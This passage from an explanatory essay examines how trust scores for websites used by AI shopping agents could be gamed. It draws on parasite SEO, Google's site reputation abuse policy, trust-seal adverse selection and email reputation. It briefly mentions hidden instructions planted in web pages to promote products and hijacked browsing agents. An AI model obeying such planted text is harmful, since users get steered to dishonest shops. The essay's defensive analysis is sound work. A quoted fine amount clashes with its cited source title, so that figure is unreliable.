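- An owner who plans to close in six months gives up only about $11,200 of future earnings, which 23 thefts would cover.
- If there is only a one in ten chance that cheating will cost the shop its score, the expected loss is $10,000.
- If a site with an equally good score is for sale at $5,000, the owner risks only $5,000, because that is the price of starting again.

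Most shopkeepers wouldn't steal card numbers for any amount of money. But the owner of a shop with a high trust score may sell it, and the highest bidder could be willing to steal customers' card numbers.

### What people did to search rankings

Search engines have ranked sites by links and reputation for more than 25 years, and markets have formed for both. Google's spam policies prohibit buying, selling or exchanging links to improve a ranking, which includes sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link. Google allows paid links if they carry a nofollow or similar label.

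Other people buy expired domains for their search rankings. Google's examples include casino content on the former site of an elementary school and medical products on the former site of a medical charity.

Renting space on an established site is cheaper than buying one. In parasite SEO (search engine optimization), an outside company pays such a site to publish its pages so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, cites one practitioner's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host's authority. If each stolen card number brought in $500, four would cover a $2,000 placement.

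The method works because Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. A trust score for a whole domain is based on the same assumption, and there are usually no human reviewers to correct it.

There are already signs of a similar market for influencing AI systems. Google now counts attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. In August 2026, the trade site Search Engine Journal advertised a webinar on which sources AI systems cite in each industry and how to become one of them. The advertisement ran beside Montti's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2026). The archive searches by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google also found hidden instructions that promoted a business or product.

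This is evidence that people want to influence what AI systems say. There is much less evidence that honest shops are redesigning themselves for agents that make purchases, perhaps because few agents yet choose shops by a published score.

### Google's policy on rented reputations

In March 2024, Google announced a rule against what it calls site reputation abuse, and it began enforcing the rule in May. The rule covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly to exploit the site's existing ranking. Sites may still host other third-party content, and Google exempts forums, comment sections and syndicated news.

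According to Rijo, coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking within about a day after enforcement began. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal avoided penalties because they had already blocked their coupon directories from search. Google relied on human reviewers, whose penalties applied only to the offending section. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warned that moving a penalized section elsewhere on the same domain wouldn't solve the problem and might lead to broader action.

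Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which earn a commission on sales, are ordinary sources of income. The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025, according to The Current. In November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It said Google's policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

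Google argues in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that if a payday lender pays a respected website to publish its offers, users think they are dealing with the website itself. Google says the practice also pushes down smaller sites that rank on their own merits. It adds that a German court has already dismissed a similar claim and found its policy against the practice reasonable.

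The dispute was over whether to penalize a section of a website for relying on the host site's reputation. Both sides have a point, because the same contract can produce a useful coupon page or a scam.

After offering changes in May 2026, Google split its enforcement by region. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that from August 30, penalties no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they continue elsewhere. Google may instead separate the section from its host there, so that the section ranks independently over time. In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. The policy page still described both systems in late November.

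*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares the European approach to withdrawing a subsidy. This approach is also sensible for scoring sites for agents, since a coupon section run by an outside company should be scored on its own record. But under Google's change, a separated section loses its host's ranking signals only gradually. The dishonest shop in the earlier example needed only 12 days, so an agent should treat a rented section as a new site from the start.

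### Why certified sites were less trustworthy

A trust seal is a badge that a certifying organization lets a site display, usually for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than sites without them. The study covered about half a million popular sites and two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It gave a different email address to each web form to see which ones led to junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. These were the results:

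| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. BBBOnLine's sites did better than average, but chance could explain this, since only about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy at the average rate.

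Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts mostly the people it suits least. A site with bad practices gains more from looking safe, so it has more reason to apply for a certificate. TRUSTe did little to turn such sites away. It relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year.

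BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, but it had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the program to new applicants.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. The trend fits the idea that reputable early members made the seal valuable and less reputable sites then used it.

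TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes was too quick to call sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman singled out was on its customer list by mistake. The tests measured something different from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a certified site to send hundreds of emails a week, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But most people who see a trust seal probably expect it to rule out spyware and large amounts of junk mail.

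The study suggests that a feature should raise a site's trust score only if honest sites have it more often than dishonest ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones, so a site with its seal was more likely to be untrustworthy than a site without it.

A score for agents would probably have the same result if sites applied for it, paid the scorer and supplied the evidence themselves. Scoring every site, whether or not its owner wants a score, avoids the problem of who applies. Owners could still choose which optional evidence to provide, such as an extended-validation certificate or a file that describes the site to agents.

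A fee doesn't solve the problem, because it costs honest and dishonest sites the same, and the dishonest ones may earn it back faster. A deposit that a site forfeits if it cheats is better, since honest owners expect to get it back. But the deposit must exceed what the site could steal before anyone notices, and many small shops couldn't afford one that large.

### What happened with email

Email is the closest precedent for scoring unknown parties on this scale. Mail providers score the servers and domains that send messages, based on users' complaints, blocklists and past sending volume. They put messages from low-scoring senders in the spam folder or block them entirely.

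Email providers deal with new senders partly by limiting how much mail they can send. A company with a new mail server normally starts with a few messages a day and sends more over several weeks as its reputation grows. Agents could similarly place small orders with a new shop at first, then larger ones as deliveries arrive. Spammers respond by spreading their messages over many addresses so that each one stays below the limit, and fake shops could spread their sales over many domains in the same way.

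Scores have also pushed senders to improve. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate them and to keep complaints below 0.3 percent. Authentication makes it harder to forge a sender's address, but it doesn't prove that the sender is honest, because a spammer can authenticate messages too.

Small senders often share a mail server with strangers, and one spammer can harm delivery for everyone on it. Many organizations avoid this by paying a large email company to send their messages, which makes them dependent on that company. If agents distrusted unfamiliar domains, small shops might move to large marketplaces for the same reason.

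Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, has been sued and attacked over its listings. The marketing company e360 Insight sued it in Illinois in 2006 for listing e360 as a spammer, and won $11.7 million by default after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. In 2011 an appeals court reduced this to $3 because e360 hadn't proved its losses. In 2013, attackers flooded Spamhaus with traffic in a dispute over its listing of CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company. Operators of widely used scores for agents should expect similar lawsuits and attacks.

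Email recipients can usually recognize spam and report it with a click, but a hijacked browsing agent may not detect that anything went wrong.

### Effects on honest sites

Established sites benefit most from scores. If new pages inherit a domain's standing, a newspaper's new coupon section starts with a higher score than a specialist site with better coupons. A critic quoted by PPC Land complained that the European investigation protected large publishers' income from such sections, while independent publishers who had lost their search traffic got only a meeting with Google.

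Scores also discourage sites from linking to other sites. SiteAdvisor lowered a site's rating for linking to badly rated sites, so every link carried a risk. Under TrustRank, a site can raise its score by linking only to sites that link back. If owners respond by removing their links or telling search engines to ignore them, link-based schemes lose the evidence they depend on.

Comments create a similar problem. In the shop example, if an unmoderated comment section carries a 1 percent monthly chance of destroying a standing worth $100,000, the owner should pay up to $1,000 a month to remove that risk. This could pay for a moderator, who would protect agents from some hostile content on reputable domains. But if the comments earn less than a moderator costs, the owner will delete them, and users will lose the first-hand reports in them.

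A scheme can encourage moderation by scoring how quickly an owner removes reported content, instead of penalizing every hostile comment. Likewise, an owner who installs updates promptly and repairs a hacked page within hours should keep most of the site's score, because otherwise owners will have a reason to hide break-ins.

False reports become more tempting as scores become more valuable. A rival that expected to win a tenth of the shop's customers could gain about $10,000 by destroying the shop's standing. That would buy 3.7 million false reports at the prices Xiong and colleagues found on the Base blockchain. The rival could also post a malicious comment on the shop's page and then report it. Checks on the rater's honesty would not catch this, because the report would be true.

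Honest sites would also depend on whoever keeps the score. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). A company that ran both a shopping service and the scores that agents use would also be tempted to favour its own service. This would be harder to catch than in search results, because users would see only the shop their agent chose.

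### Appeals, competing scorers and liability

**Appeals** let honest owners correct mistakes. Google offers site owners a formal review of penalties for site reputation abuse, and some can then take the dispute to mediation. In the EEA, Google has promised quick answers with more detailed reasons. An attacker can use appeals to learn what triggered the penalty, or clean up a site just long enough to pass. A scheme could restore a score in stages after a successful appeal, starting by letting agents read the site. It would need to limit repeated appeals, since someone with a thousand domains could otherwise overwhelm the reviewers.

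Publishing criteria helps honest owners comply and makes favouritism easier to spot, but it also shows attackers what to imitate. Google's reviewers consider whether a section matches its host's design, how good the content is, who takes responsibility for it, and whether copies appear elsewhere. A scammer could copy the design and invent an editor in an afternoon. Google allows for this by treating no single factor as decisive. It is safer to publish criteria that stay hard to meet even when everyone knows them, such as years of deliveries confirmed by unrelated customers.

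**Competing scorers** reduce dependence on one company. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data* (2026) proposed that Google give rival search engines access to its ranking and click data, which would make competition easier. How much an attacker gains depends on how agents combine the scores. Suppose three scorers each accept 10 percent of hostile sites and reject 5 percent of honest ones, and make their mistakes independently:

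| The agent accepts a site if | Hostile sites accepted | Honest sites rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any scorer accepts it | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| At least two accept it | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three accept it | 0.1% | 14.3% |

If one approval is enough, attackers will look for the most lenient scorer, and scorers paid by sites may compete to be lenient. If all three scorers must approve, a rival can shut out an honest shop by misleading just one. A majority rule avoids both problems in this example. It would work less well with real scorers, because many would rely on the same blocklists and make the same mistakes.

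**Liability** gives those who vouch for sites a reason to be careful. Edelman suggested that certifiers could be liable for negligently certifying bad sites, and that regulators could make them publish complaints. In a scheme based on links, a seed site that vouched for a fraudulent site could lose some of its influence. But an attacker could then plant a bad link on a seed site to discredit it, and cautious seed sites might stop linking to small or new sites. The penalty should apply only to links that the seed site's owner chose to make, and should be smaller if the owner removes a bad link soon after a warning.
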